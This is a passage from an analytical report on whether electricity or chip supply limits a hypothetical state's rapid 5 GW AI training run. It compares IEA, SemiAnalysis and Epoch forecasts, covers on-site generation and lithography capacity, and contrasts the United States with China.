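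Companies have announced much more on-site capacity than they are building. The IEA counts 5.6 GW of on-site gas capacity for data centres under construction, over 70 GW in development and another 21 GW proposed. It also checked satellite images of 63 of the planned plants, which total 50 GW. Construction had not started on nearly 90 percent of that capacity in February 2025 and on 75 percent in February 2026. About 5 percent was complete or nearly complete at both dates.

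The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030, enough to serve 9 to 20 GW of data centres. It doubts that building on-site plants at large scale will be faster than connecting to the grid, because turbines are backlogged, plants need permits and some regions lack pipeline capacity.

Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect far more on-site generation than the IEA in *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis forecast from June. They forecast that American data centres will add 21 GW of capacity in 2026, rising to 84 GW in 2030, with on-site plants powering well over half of new sites from 2028. That would mean more than 42 GW of new on-site supply in 2030 alone, compared with the IEA's total of at most 27 GW.

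They reason that the grid cannot supply the difference, because it gains only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year and factories and other customers want some of that. They estimate that the country's spare capacity will run out in 2027. Utilities also miss their delivery dates, often without paying a penalty. A utility that promises 500 MW for 2027 may later delay delivery until 2029.

The two forecasts nearly agree on large turbines. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate a wait of three to four years for the turbine and four to six years to plan and build a combined-cycle plant. The forecasts differ on smaller equipment. SemiAnalysis thinks its manufacturers have overcome the shortage faster than many people expected. Small generators need little site work, so a project that had not started construction in February 2026 could be running in 2027.

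The IEA's satellite count is better evidence of the pace so far because it records what companies have built. SemiAnalysis relies more on orders and plans, and it sells its forecasts to companies in this market. A state attempting a breakout would put its own project ahead of others, so it would probably do better than the IEA's average, but it could not count on getting all the supply that SemiAnalysis expects.

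### Spare generators and gas supply

A site without a grid connection needs its own spare generators. Suppose 20 turbines of 50 MW each serve a 1 GW load, and each turbine is available 95 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all 20 are available only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). With 24 turbines, at least 20 are available 99.4 percent of the time, and with 26, about 99.98 percent. The IEA estimates that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to match the reliability of a good grid. If the turbines were available only 85 percent of the time, their electricity would cost $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas.

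A training run does not need that much reliability, because it can restart from its last save. Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designs many of its AI data centres for 99 percent uptime, without backup generators. Over a 100-day run, 99 percent uptime means losing about one day. Newkirk and colleagues also find that going from 90 to 99 percent is worth the cost almost everywhere, while going to 99.9 percent is not worth it anywhere if only the value of the computing is counted. A breakout site could therefore manage with about 20 percent extra capacity, or 4.8 GW for a 4 GW load.

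Spare turbines do not help if the gas stops. At 40 percent efficiency, 4 GW of generators burn about 0.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a large share of what one long-distance pipeline can carry. Most sites have only one pipeline nearby, and a fault on it would stop every turbine. A developer can guard against this by storing diesel and buying turbines that burn either fuel, or by building near a second pipeline. At $4 per million British thermal units, gas for 100 days would cost about $330 million, or 0.3 percent of the roughly $120 billion cost of a 4 GW data centre.

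### Sudden swings in demand

The chips in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. They draw full power during the heavy arithmetic and much less while they exchange results or save their progress. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) explains that network problems in a very large cluster can leave the chips idle for up to a few seconds, and that power demand can also drop sharply when a run ends.

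Generators cannot change their output as fast as a data centre's demand can change. In a case that the IEA cites, demand from part of a data centre rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, fossil-fuel generators can change their output by 5 to 50 MW per minute, so even a fast one would need about half a minute to match that increase.

In the meantime, energy stored in the generators' spinning parts has to cover the gap, which changes their speed and therefore the frequency of the electricity.

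change in frequency per second = normal frequency × sudden change in load ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators)

The IEA's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, describes swings of more than half of the servers' rated load within a second. At a 1 GW site that would be about 500 MW. Turbines totaling 1.3 GW might store about 5,200 megawatt-seconds in their rotation, so the frequency would change by 60 × 500 ÷ (2 × 5,200), or almost 3 hertz per second. Texas's grid operator treats 60.4 hertz as dangerous, and a drop in load of that size would push the site past it in about a seventh of a second. The whole Texas grid stores perhaps 40 times as much energy, so the same swing would change its frequency far more slowly.

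According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), repeated swings also speed up fatigue in turbine shafts, and a state that broke a turbine might wait years for a replacement.

Companies mostly use batteries to handle swings in the chips' power demand, because a battery can change its output almost instantly while the generators run steadily. xAI installed Tesla batteries at Memphis. Engineers can also keep demand level by making the chips do pointless calculations during pauses, though this wastes electricity. A 4 GW site that needed batteries for half its load would have to install 2 GW. The IEA counts about 5 GW of such batteries at all the world's data centres in 2025, so this would be a large order, but other equipment would probably take longer to arrive.

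One advantage of an isolated site is that it cannot destabilize the grid by disconnecting suddenly. A study for Texas's grid operator put the danger point there at a sudden loss of 2.6 GW of demand, about half of what a 5 GW site uses.

### The Ohio Valley plants of the 1950s

The United States has built multi-gigawatt supply for a single strategic customer before. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Atomic Energy Commission needed about 2 GW for a new uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, which was more than local utilities could spare. A group of private utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply the plant, and that October the commission signed a 25-year contract for the power.

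The corporation built two coal plants at once, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, with a combined capacity of about 2.4 GW. The first units started in early 1955, a little over two years after the contract, and the last in early 1956. The project, including high-voltage lines to the enrichment plant, took about three and a half years.

A modern state probably could not copy this directly. The utilities chose a proven design and built 11 nearly identical units, and American factories at the time could make large steam turbines in quantity. The government was also steering steel and other scarce materials to defence work. The enrichment plant drew a steady load, so its generators did not have to handle sudden swings in demand. But the case suggests how long it takes to build a few gigawatts when the government is the customer and money is no obstacle. Even with priority over other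 buyers, the utilities needed more than two years to deliver the first power.

### Adding 4 GW on site in the 5 GW case

The state already has 1 GW at its largest site. To supply another 4 GW, it needs to install about 4.8 to 6.8 GW of generators.

| Estimate | What the state does | Power ready | Run finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes over small turbines, engines and fuel cells that other buyers have ordered | 18 months | 21 months |
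| Central | Gets priority at the factories and mixes gas with some solar | 30 months | 33 months |
| High | Waits its turn for large turbines | 60 months | 63 months |

These figures are judgements, since nobody has built 4 GW of on-site supply for one data centre. The low estimate would require about as much equipment as all the on-site gas capacity the IEA found under construction, installed about four times as fast as xAI installed power at Colossus 2. The central estimate is also ambitious, since it means adding about 1.6 GW a year, more than twice the Ohio Valley plants' 0.7 GW a year. The high estimate could be too short, because five years is only the lower end of the turbine wait the IEA reports.

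On-site power would therefore arrive about six months sooner than a grid connection on the low estimates (18 months against 24) and about a year and a half sooner on the high ones (60 against 78). Taking over existing data centres would still be much faster, at 5.5 to 8 months including the run. If the state decided in December 2026, it would have on-site power in mid-2029 on the central estimate, when the largest commercial runs may already be drawing 5 GW.

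The state could also start before all 4 GW arrive, because it can switch on small generators one by one. A run of the same size needs only 1.9 GW if it lasts eight and a half months. The existing site has 1 GW, so the state would need about 1.1 GW of new generators, including spares. xAI took about 16 months to reach a similar scale at Colossus 2. If the state did it in 12 months, the run would finish in 20 or 21 months, about as soon as in the low estimate, with less than a quarter of the equipment.

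## How to tell whether chips or power is the tighter limit

In the 5 GW case, on-site generators would take 18 to 60 months to supply a new 4 GW site, and a grid connection would take 24 to 78 months. Power limits the speed of a breakout only if the chips and buildings are ready sooner. The industry disagrees about which limit is tighter. Microsoft's chief executive has complained of having chips he could not plug in, while some chip analysts expect chip factories to limit AI for the rest of the decade.

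### The test

A site's ready date is the latest of its chip, power and building dates. The binding constraint is the input that would bring that date forward if it arrived sooner. Suppose a site will have its chips in month 12, its buildings in month 18 and its power in month 30. Getting the power six months earlier would make the site ready in month 24, while getting the chips earlier would not change the ready date. Faster power can gain at most 12 months, because the buildings won't be ready until month 18. An analyst therefore needs the second-latest date as well as the latest. If power and buildings are both due in month 18, the state has to speed up both to gain anything.

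Large sites receive their equipment in stages, and for them the analyst can compare running totals:

usable capacity = smallest of (chips delivered, power energised, halls finished), each in GW

A site with enough chips to draw 3 GW, halls for 2.5 GW and power for 2 GW can run 2 GW of chips. Which of the three is the limit can change from quarter to quarter as each total grows.

Chips and power can also partly substitute for each other. Patel estimates that AI chips draw about 1 watt per square millimetre of silicon, and that doubling this might raise their performance by 20 percent. An operator with spare power and too few chips might accept that small gain for the extra power. An operator short of power would instead run more chips, each below its rated power. How much power operators supply to each chip is therefore a clue to whether they are short of chips or power.

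### Signs an analyst can check

Outsiders rarely know all three dates, but shortages leave traces in inventories and prices.

| Sign | Suggests a shortage of | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage long after delivery | Power or buildings | Installation takes months even when nothing is short |
| Powered halls standing empty | Chips | The owner may be waiting for one particular model |
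| Rising rents for installed chips | Computing in general | The rent covers the chip, its power and its space together |
| Rising prices for memory and other chip parts | Chips | Long contracts delay the rise |
| High premiums for fast power | Power | A buyer who can pay to end a shortage soon escapes it |

Counts of idle chips need the most careful interpretation, because chips also sit idle while they wait to be installed. The number waiting at any time is roughly monthly deliveries multiplied by the months each chip waits. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. If installation took three months, about 2 million H100-equivalents would be idle at any time even without a power shortage. Idle chips suggest a shortage of power or buildings only when their number grows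 faster than deliveries.

An analyst can't tell from H100 rents alone whether chips or power is scarcer, because the rent covers the chip, its power and the hall, and a shortage of any of the three raises it. Comparing the price of an uninstalled chip with the price of an empty, powered hall would help separate them. The hall should command a premium if power is scarce, while owners of empty halls should be cutting their prices if chips are scarce.

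### Chips without a place to plug them in

The best-known evidence that power is the tighter limit comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In a podcast interview in late 2025, he was asked about a possible surplus of computing in the next two to three years and replied that the biggest problem was power, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying that a company could end up with chips in inventory that it could not plug in, and that this was already his problem. "It's not a supply issue of chips," he said. He was short of "warm shells", meaning empty data centres with power and other services already in place.

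Nadella's statement is fairly credible because a company gains little by admitting that expensive chips are idle. But he did not say how many chips were waiting, or for how long. A warm shell combines a building with its power supply, and he described the problem as finishing buildings quickly enough close to power, so Microsoft might have been short of builders as well as electricity. He also had a commercial reason to frame the problem this way, because hearing that customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could switch on would reassure investors who feared a glut.

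Evidence from the grid supports him. The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. Ontiveros and colleagues report that the auction for 2027/2028 secured about 134 GW, with a reserve of 14.4 percent over expected peak demand against a target of 20 percent. That left PJM about 6.5 GW short, which is more than the 5 GW run would draw. They also expect the country to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027.

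Buyers are paying to get around the power shortage. Many have to post deposits or letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay), or agree to pay for power whether or not they use it. Switch, a data centre company, arranged a multi-billion-dollar letter-of-credit facility in 2026 to back such commitments. These commitments are good evidence that developers expect power to arrive after their chips, and they suggest that some developers can avoid the delay by paying.

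In April 2025, the IEA estimated that grid constraints put about 20 percent of planned data centre projects at risk of delay. A year later, it found that bottlenecks had worsened for both energy equipment and advanced chips, and said they made very fast near-term growth less likely despite record investment. Its finding that chips are also short is somewhat more credible because an energy agency might be expected to stress energy.

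Some widely quoted sources give weaker support for the claim that electricity is the main limit. CSIS assumes it in its paper and then discusses how to supply more power. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a finance academic at University College Dublin, makes a narrower claim in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*. He says large campuses grow faster than grid upgrades and government approvals, so they struggle to get enough power when and where they need it. He has no obvious product to sell, but he is describing individual sites.

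### Wafers, memory and lithography machines

Patel makes the most detailed case that chips are the tighter limit. Factories called fabs make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for most leading AI chips, and the newest processors use its 3-nanometre process. Other companies make the memory. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks ordinary memory chips (DRAM) so that data can reach the processor quickly.

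Fabs print the finest layers of a chip's pattern on the wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. To work out how many machines it takes to supply 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips, Patel counts 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of memory.

3-nanometre wafers: 55,000 × 20 EUV passes each = 1.1 million passes

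all wafers, by Patel's estimate: about 2 million passes

one machine: 75 wafers an hour × 90% uptime × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

machines per gigawatt: 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines per gigawatt of critical IT power. By his estimate, cooling and losses add 20 to 30 percent to the power needed, so the rate is about 2.8 machines per gigawatt of facility power. He does not explain how he counted the wafers, and an error in that count would change the result proportionally.

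Fabs around the world have 250 to 300 of these machines. ASML can make about 70 a year, and Patel expects output to reach 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. That would give about 700 machines at the end of the decade, enough to make chips drawing 200 GW of critical IT power each year if they were all used for AI. The machines for 1 GW cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data centre. ASML could presumably charge much more, but Patel doubts that the extra money would speed up production much. Each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and a light source that hits each droplet of molten tin with three laser pulses. Only a few specialists know how to make these parts.

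Lithography machines are forecast to limit chip output from 2028 onwards. Patel puts current output at 20 to 30 GW a year. At 25 GW, AI would need about 90 of the 250 to 300 machines now installed. The shortage in 2026 and 2027 is of fab space, because a new fab takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built a data centre in eight months.

Memory is the most pressing part of this shortage. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so Patel expects little new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. The IEA also expects high-bandwidth memory to stay in short supply until at least the end of 2027. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Because different organisations agree on the memory shortage, it is the best-supported part of the case that chips are the tighter limit.

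AI companies can still take memory from other industries. Patel expects worldwide smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, mainly because memory has become expensive. A state with its own memory makers could order the same shift, but it would take longer than redirecting a data centre because the makers would have to switch from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth stacks.

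### How firm the limit on chips is

Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the industry could not go back to older 7-nanometre factories, which can work without EUV machines. Nvidia's older A100 chip does about a third as much work as its successor, the B100, in 16-bit calculations, and part of that gap is due to differences in chip design.

Patel accepts that this could happen if computing becomes valuable enough, but he thinks the loss would be much larger than threefold because large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. He says Nvidia's Blackwell generation outperforms the H100 about 20-fold at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second per user. But he also notes that both generations use the same manufacturing process, which partly undercuts his point. The gain came from design and networking, and chipmakers could apply some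 of those improvements to chips made in older factories. These chips would draw more power for the same work, so a state that relied on them would need more electricity.

Patel's estimate also leaves out improvements to ASML's machines, although he expects the company to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Computing can grow even under a fixed cap in gigawatts, because each generation of chips completes more FLOP per watt.

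Rental prices are his evidence that chips are already scarce. If Nvidia could make as many new chips as customers wanted, he reasons, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts at $2.40 an hour. He attributes the higher price to better models, which let the same chip do more valuable work. These contracts are strong evidence that computing is scarce, but weaker evidence that chips in particular are, because the rented H100s already have power and a power shortage would also raise their price.

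Google is a clearer case of halls waiting for chips. According to Patel, it has had to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips because it could not get enough of its own TPUs made. When it asked TSMC for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Patel calls this a narrative he pieced together from supply data. In the same interview, he says that construction delays have kept Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google from delivering all the capacity they promised. Some of these companies were therefore short of both chips and halls within a span of a few months.

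His firm sells data on both chips and power, so concern about either could bring it customers. It has no obvious reason to name chips rather than power as the tighter limit. He is probably more reliable on orders already placed than on forecasts for 2030.

### Epoch's argument that power is less of a limit

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI, 17 December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It appeared in Epoch's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose articles give their writers' views and not necessarily Epoch's.

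Ostrovsky takes a similar position in Epoch's later overview. He expects American AI data centres to need about 100 GW by 2030 if trends continue, not far below what all of American industry uses, and he thinks supply can probably keep up. American power generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and electricity prices have barely risen since the early 2000s after inflation. That suggests companies built few plants because nobody needed more. Like Patel, he thinks a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. He cites how quickly xAI brought its first 140 MW online.

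The cost argument is persuasive, but a buyer's willingness to pay does not guarantee a delivery date. Steady prices over 20 years are weak evidence of how quickly turbine factories can expand, and xAI's 140 MW is about 3% of the new supply in the 5 GW case. Ostrovsky also writes that grid connections have held AI companies back. His forecast supports the view that the United States can power its AI industry by 2030, but it is less useful for judging whether a state could get 4 GW at one site in 18 months.

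### What changed in the second half of 2026

Chip output rose quickly after Patel's interview. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer models are faster. Google could not get enough of these chips a year earlier.

Demand seems to have grown even faster. In May, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In November, Epoch still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

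The pause in Texas, which began in August, tightened the limit on power by holding back large data centres that had completed every other ERCOT step. On-site equipment, however, may have become easier to find. Ontiveros and colleagues reported in June that more turbines were reaching the resale market, and their firm considers many reports of data centre delays exaggerated.

Chips probably became less of an obstacle over these months than firm grid connections in Texas, though this judgement is tentative. Epoch counts chips that makers have sold or shipped, so its totals would keep rising even if many of those chips were waiting for power.

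Money may also limit companies. The IEA reports that technology companies can no longer pay for data centres out of their own funds, so construction depends on investors' confidence. This would matter less to a state attempting a breakout.

### Different questions behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claims have a place and a date attached.

| Source | Place | Period | What is short |
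|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella | Microsoft's own sites | Late 2025 | Finished buildings with power |
| Ontiveros and colleagues | The US grid | From 2027 | Dependable grid power |
| Ostrovsky | The United States | To 2030 | Probably not power, if buyers pay enough |
| Patel | The world | 2026 and 2027 | Memory and fab space |
| Patel | The world | 2028 to 2030 | Lithography machines |

Nadella and Patel can both be right, because one company can have chips it can't plug in while chips are scarce worldwide. Patel also agrees with Ontiveros, who works at the same firm. Patel expects developers to find enough power of some kind, and Ontiveros explains why much of it will have to come from outside the grid.

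The time of day also matters. Works in Progress reports that peak solar output in Texas grew from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. In 2020, power at 1 p.m. was worth 93 percent as much as power in the most expensive hour, but by 2025 that had fallen to 39 percent. Texas can therefore have cheap electricity at midday and very little spare power after sunset, when a training run still needs its full supply.

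Even after these distinctions, the estimates disagree. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, which adds about 53 GW of average demand. If data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, that growth requires 66 to 88 GW of new capacity over five years, or 13 to 18 GW a year. Patel puts current chip output higher, at 20 to 30 GW of critical IT power a year. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add 84 GW in 2030 alone.

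If the IEA's projections are right, AI would need at most about 50 of ASML's machines, and lithography would not limit it this decade. Many of the chips now leaving the factories would then have to wait for power or replace older ones. The projections have the strength of starting from data centres' actual consumption, but they may be too low, because AI has recently grown faster than most forecasts. The growth of data centre electricity use in 2026 and 2027 should show whether they are too low.

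### The test on the 5 GW case

If the state takes over five of its existing sites, it already has the chips, power and buildings. Its speed is then limited by the links and software rather than by chips or power.

A single 5 GW site is different because the state could most easily fill it with chips from its own fleet. It has 1 GW there already and has to add 4 GW, or about 3.2 GW of critical IT power. At the H100's power draw, the new capacity would hold about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, around 40 percent of those in the state's 10 GW of data centres. The chips could keep working where they are until the new halls were ready. Moving them would take months and some would break, but the state would not have to wait for a factory to make new ones.

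If the state wants to keep its ordinary services running, it has to buy new chips. Epoch estimates that the total stood at 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and is growing 2.6-fold a year, which implies that makers sold about 32 million in 2026. At the efficiency of the Colossus 2 site, those chips would need about 27 GW of critical IT power, within Patel's range of 20 to 30 GW. The state's 3.2 GW would therefore run about 13 percent of a year's output, or less than seven weeks of production.

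No buyer gets all the production, so the wait depends on the state's share:

months of deliveries = 12 × 3.2 ÷ (25 × share of world output)

The table adds 12 months before deliveries start because TSMC had little to offer Google for the following year. It also adds three months to install the last chips.

| Share of world output | Chip date if output stays at 25 GW a year | Chip date if output doubles before deliveries start |
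|---|---|---|
| 25% | Month 21 | Month 18 |
| 10% | Month 30 | Month 23 |
| 5% | Month 46 | Month 30 |

The central estimate was that on-site power would be ready in month 30, so power is the tighter limit if the state can get more than about 10 percent of world chip output, or more than about 5 percent if output doubles. Patel thinks OpenAI will have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell chips installed in 2026, so a government that could claim one leading company's allocation would be well above both thresholds. If the state got its generators in 18 months, the low estimate, it would need a quarter of chip output, even if output doubled, to have the chips by then. If it waited 60 months for large turbines, power would be the limit even at a 5 percent share.

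Lithography barely limits chip supply at this scale, because making the chips takes about 11 machines for a year, or 4 percent of those installed. The chips also need about 176,000 3-nanometre wafers and 544,000 memory wafers. Memory is the most likely cause of a late delivery, because it will be in short supply until at least the end of 2027.

None of these dates can be earlier than the buildings allow. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months to build, and the state needs four times as much space. Patel's interviewer put the workforce at the 1.2 GW Abilene site at about 5,000, so 4 GW might need some 17,000 people at once. If construction takes 18 months, a state with a quarter of world chip output could gain 9 to 12 months by bringing its power forward from month 30. To gain more, it would also have to speed up construction and chip production.

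These results assume that the state can buy from the leading chipmakers. A state under export controls would have to rely on chips from its own factories, and filling even a 4 GW site with chips could then take longer than supplying it with power.

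## The United States and China compared

The United States and China are the states best placed to attempt a breakout. American companies hold most of the world's AI chips but may have to wait years for grid connections. China adds generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States but gets a small fraction of the chips.

| Measure | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
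| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | 543 GW | Official statistics |
| Part of it that counts at peak demand | About 15 GW | About 170 GW | Rough estimates |
| Spare margin at peak | Almost none nationally | 10 to 40 percent | Estimates, China's from official totals |
| Time to connect a 1 GW data centre | 2 to 4.5 years, or 5 to 9 with a new long-distance line | No published figure | Judgement from US rules and practice |
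| AI capacity running in late 2026 | About 36 GW | About 5 to 10 GW | Estimates from chip counts |
| AI chips obtained in 2026 | About 23 million H100-equivalents | 1 to 3 million | Estimates from sales and production |

Only the top row comes from government statistics. The Chinese figures in the bottom two rows could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### What slows American power

Developers added 53 GW to the American grid in 2025, the most since 2002, and plan to add 86 GW in 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, from the US Energy Information Administration. Solar makes up 51 percent of the 2026 plans, batteries 28 percent and wind 14 percent. If solar and wind are counted at the shares PJM uses for peak demand, the planned 56 GW would count as about 10 GW. Batteries can supply power for a few hours, but other sources have to charge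 them.

The capacity of plants that run on demand barely grew in 2025. Gas capacity rose by 5.7 GW and coal fell by 4.4 GW, while fossil and nuclear capacity combined grew by less than 0.8 GW (Electrek 2026). That fits the estimate by Ontiveros and colleagues that the grid gains about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year.

The delays are worst where data centres cluster, as in Northern Virginia and Texas. A Singapore engineering professor told The Straits Times (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*) that American factories make too few transformers, so utilities import them from countries including China. In a breakout, China could withhold some of that supply.

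The federal government has mostly worked on permits and existing sites. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and in May he told the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. In July he ordered faster federal permits for large data centres and for the power lines and the gas, nuclear and geothermal equipment that serve them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centres with power plants beside them. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion towards restarting the reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor's capacity of 835 MW is slightly more than the country's net gain in fossil and nuclear capacity that year.

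None of these measures moves a data centre up the queue for transformers or turbines. Developers can usually get permits while they wait for equipment, so faster permitting saves little time unless the permit is the last thing missing. The administration has also slowed some new power supply. The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk as key to AI race* reports that Trump's opposition to renewables has exposed clean energy projects to cancellations and delays. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing tougher rules for data centres, mainly to protect households from higher electricity bills.

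### Whether China has solved its power problem

The best evidence on China's new generating capacity comes from official statistics. China has added more capacity since 2021 than the United States has in its entire history, The Business Times reports. *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) lists 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind among that year's additions. The remaining 109 GW or so was mostly coal, gas, hydro and nuclear. If the shares of solar and wind capacity that PJM counts toward peak demand applied in China, and its 84 percent share for coal applied to everything else, about 170 GW of the 2025 additions would count at peak.

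The same method gives a rough estimate of China's spare margin. At the end of 2025 China had 3.89 TW of capacity, including 1.20 TW of solar and 0.64 TW of wind. Applying PJM's shares reduces the total to about 2.1 TW, some 40 percent more than the record demand of about 1.5 TW that officials reported in July 2025. Excluding wind and solar and counting only 80 percent of the rest would still leave a margin of about 10 percent. But a national margin doesn't rule out local shortages, like the one that hit Sichuan's factories in 2022.

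AI also uses a small share of China's electricity. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects data centres to account for 6 percent of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38 percent in the United States. The Chinese government plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030. BloombergNEF expects China to add more than twice that, which suggests that the target is cautious.

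Much of the surplus is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities. Since 2022 a government programme called East Data, West Computing has steered new data centres towards provinces such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap. Remote sites suit training runs, because no user is waiting for an instant answer.

One modest example of the programme is a solar farm in Zhongwei, Ningxia, which began supplying data centres directly in May 2026, according to a photo caption in Xie's newspaper column *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (2026). The site has 500 MW of solar panels, with 1.5 GW of wind turbines to follow, and would generate about half a gigawatt on average when complete.

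Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of critical IT power. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. One unconfirmed report says the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but in August 2026 only one new building was under construction. Electricity is plentiful there, so something else, most likely chips, probably limits the pace of expansion.

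China's energy regulator reported that the grid used about 96 percent of available wind power and 97 percent of solar in 2024. The unused output, called curtailment, was about 70 TWh, an average of 8 GW. A 5 GW run uses 10 to 12 TWh, so a year's curtailed energy would be more than enough. But it comes in bursts on windy nights and sunny middays, and a site running on it around the clock would also need coal plants or very large batteries.

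The reports of idle data centres rest on weaker evidence. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes, based on conversations and common estimates, that about 20 percent of China's AI chips are working at any moment. About 76 percent of racks around Horinger are reportedly occupied, but this does not necessarily conflict with the 20 percent figure, because chips in an occupied rack can be idle.

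Chinese companies are complaining of a shortage of computing. Tencent's president says training of its models will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive says its shortfall in computing could get worse over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The idle centres probably hold older chips in clusters too small for frontier training. A government could switch them on, but they would add much less to a breakout than one would expect from their number.

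### Trading electricity for weaker chips

A state with weaker chips can match a rival's FLOP by running more chips. The Straits Times describes Huawei doing this by linking hundreds of its Ascend processors into one system, which uses a lot of electricity. US export controls keep the best chipmaking machines from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors. SMIC's leading process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one Nvidia uses for Rubin, and its chips use more energy per operation.

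The extra power for the same run is:

extra power = H100-equivalents in the run × (facility watts per H100-equivalent of the weaker chip − 1,310)

The Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's older Ascend 910B and 910C chips on 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch expects the site's next building to add about 37,000 H100-equivalents of the newer Ascend 950DT on 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. Cooling and losses add 20 percent under the allowance Epoch uses for the largest cloud companies.

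| Chips | Facility watts per H100-equivalent | Power for the 5 GW case's FLOP | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,310 | 5 GW | None |
| Ascend 910B and 910C, as at Horinger | 2,500 | About 10 GW | 5 GW |
| Ascend 950DT, as projected | 4,400 | About 17 GW | 12 GW |

The newer chip does worse in this comparison. Huawei built it from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each of the 910C's two, probably because a smaller share of SMIC's small dies are defective. Epoch AI rates the newer chip's speed on 8-bit numbers at about half the H100's. The 135 MW is also a forecast for an unfinished building, so the true figure could be well below 17 GW.

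Other factors raise the amount of power Huawei's chips would need. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), while its specifications imply about 80 percent. At 60 percent, the older chips would need about 13 GW. The gap is wider against Nvidia's newest hardware. A 5 GW site full of Rubin chips would have 7.9 million H100-equivalents even on the cautious estimate, and matching it with the 950DT would take about 35 GW.

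China could plausibly supply 10 or 17 GW. The larger figure is a tenth of the dependable capacity it added in 2025, although one site drawing that much would need several of the country's largest power lines. Getting enough chips would be harder, because China would need about 7.6 million Ascend 950DTs to match 3.8 million H100s.

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 2026 chips would draw 2 to 4 GW in total, and there would be no new Huawei chips to use any power beyond that. In 100 days, Huawei's 2026 chips could complete about 23 percent of the FLOP in the 5 GW case.

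Only part of that output suits training. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a version called the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a user's request and probably fitted with slower memory. The other half comes to about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

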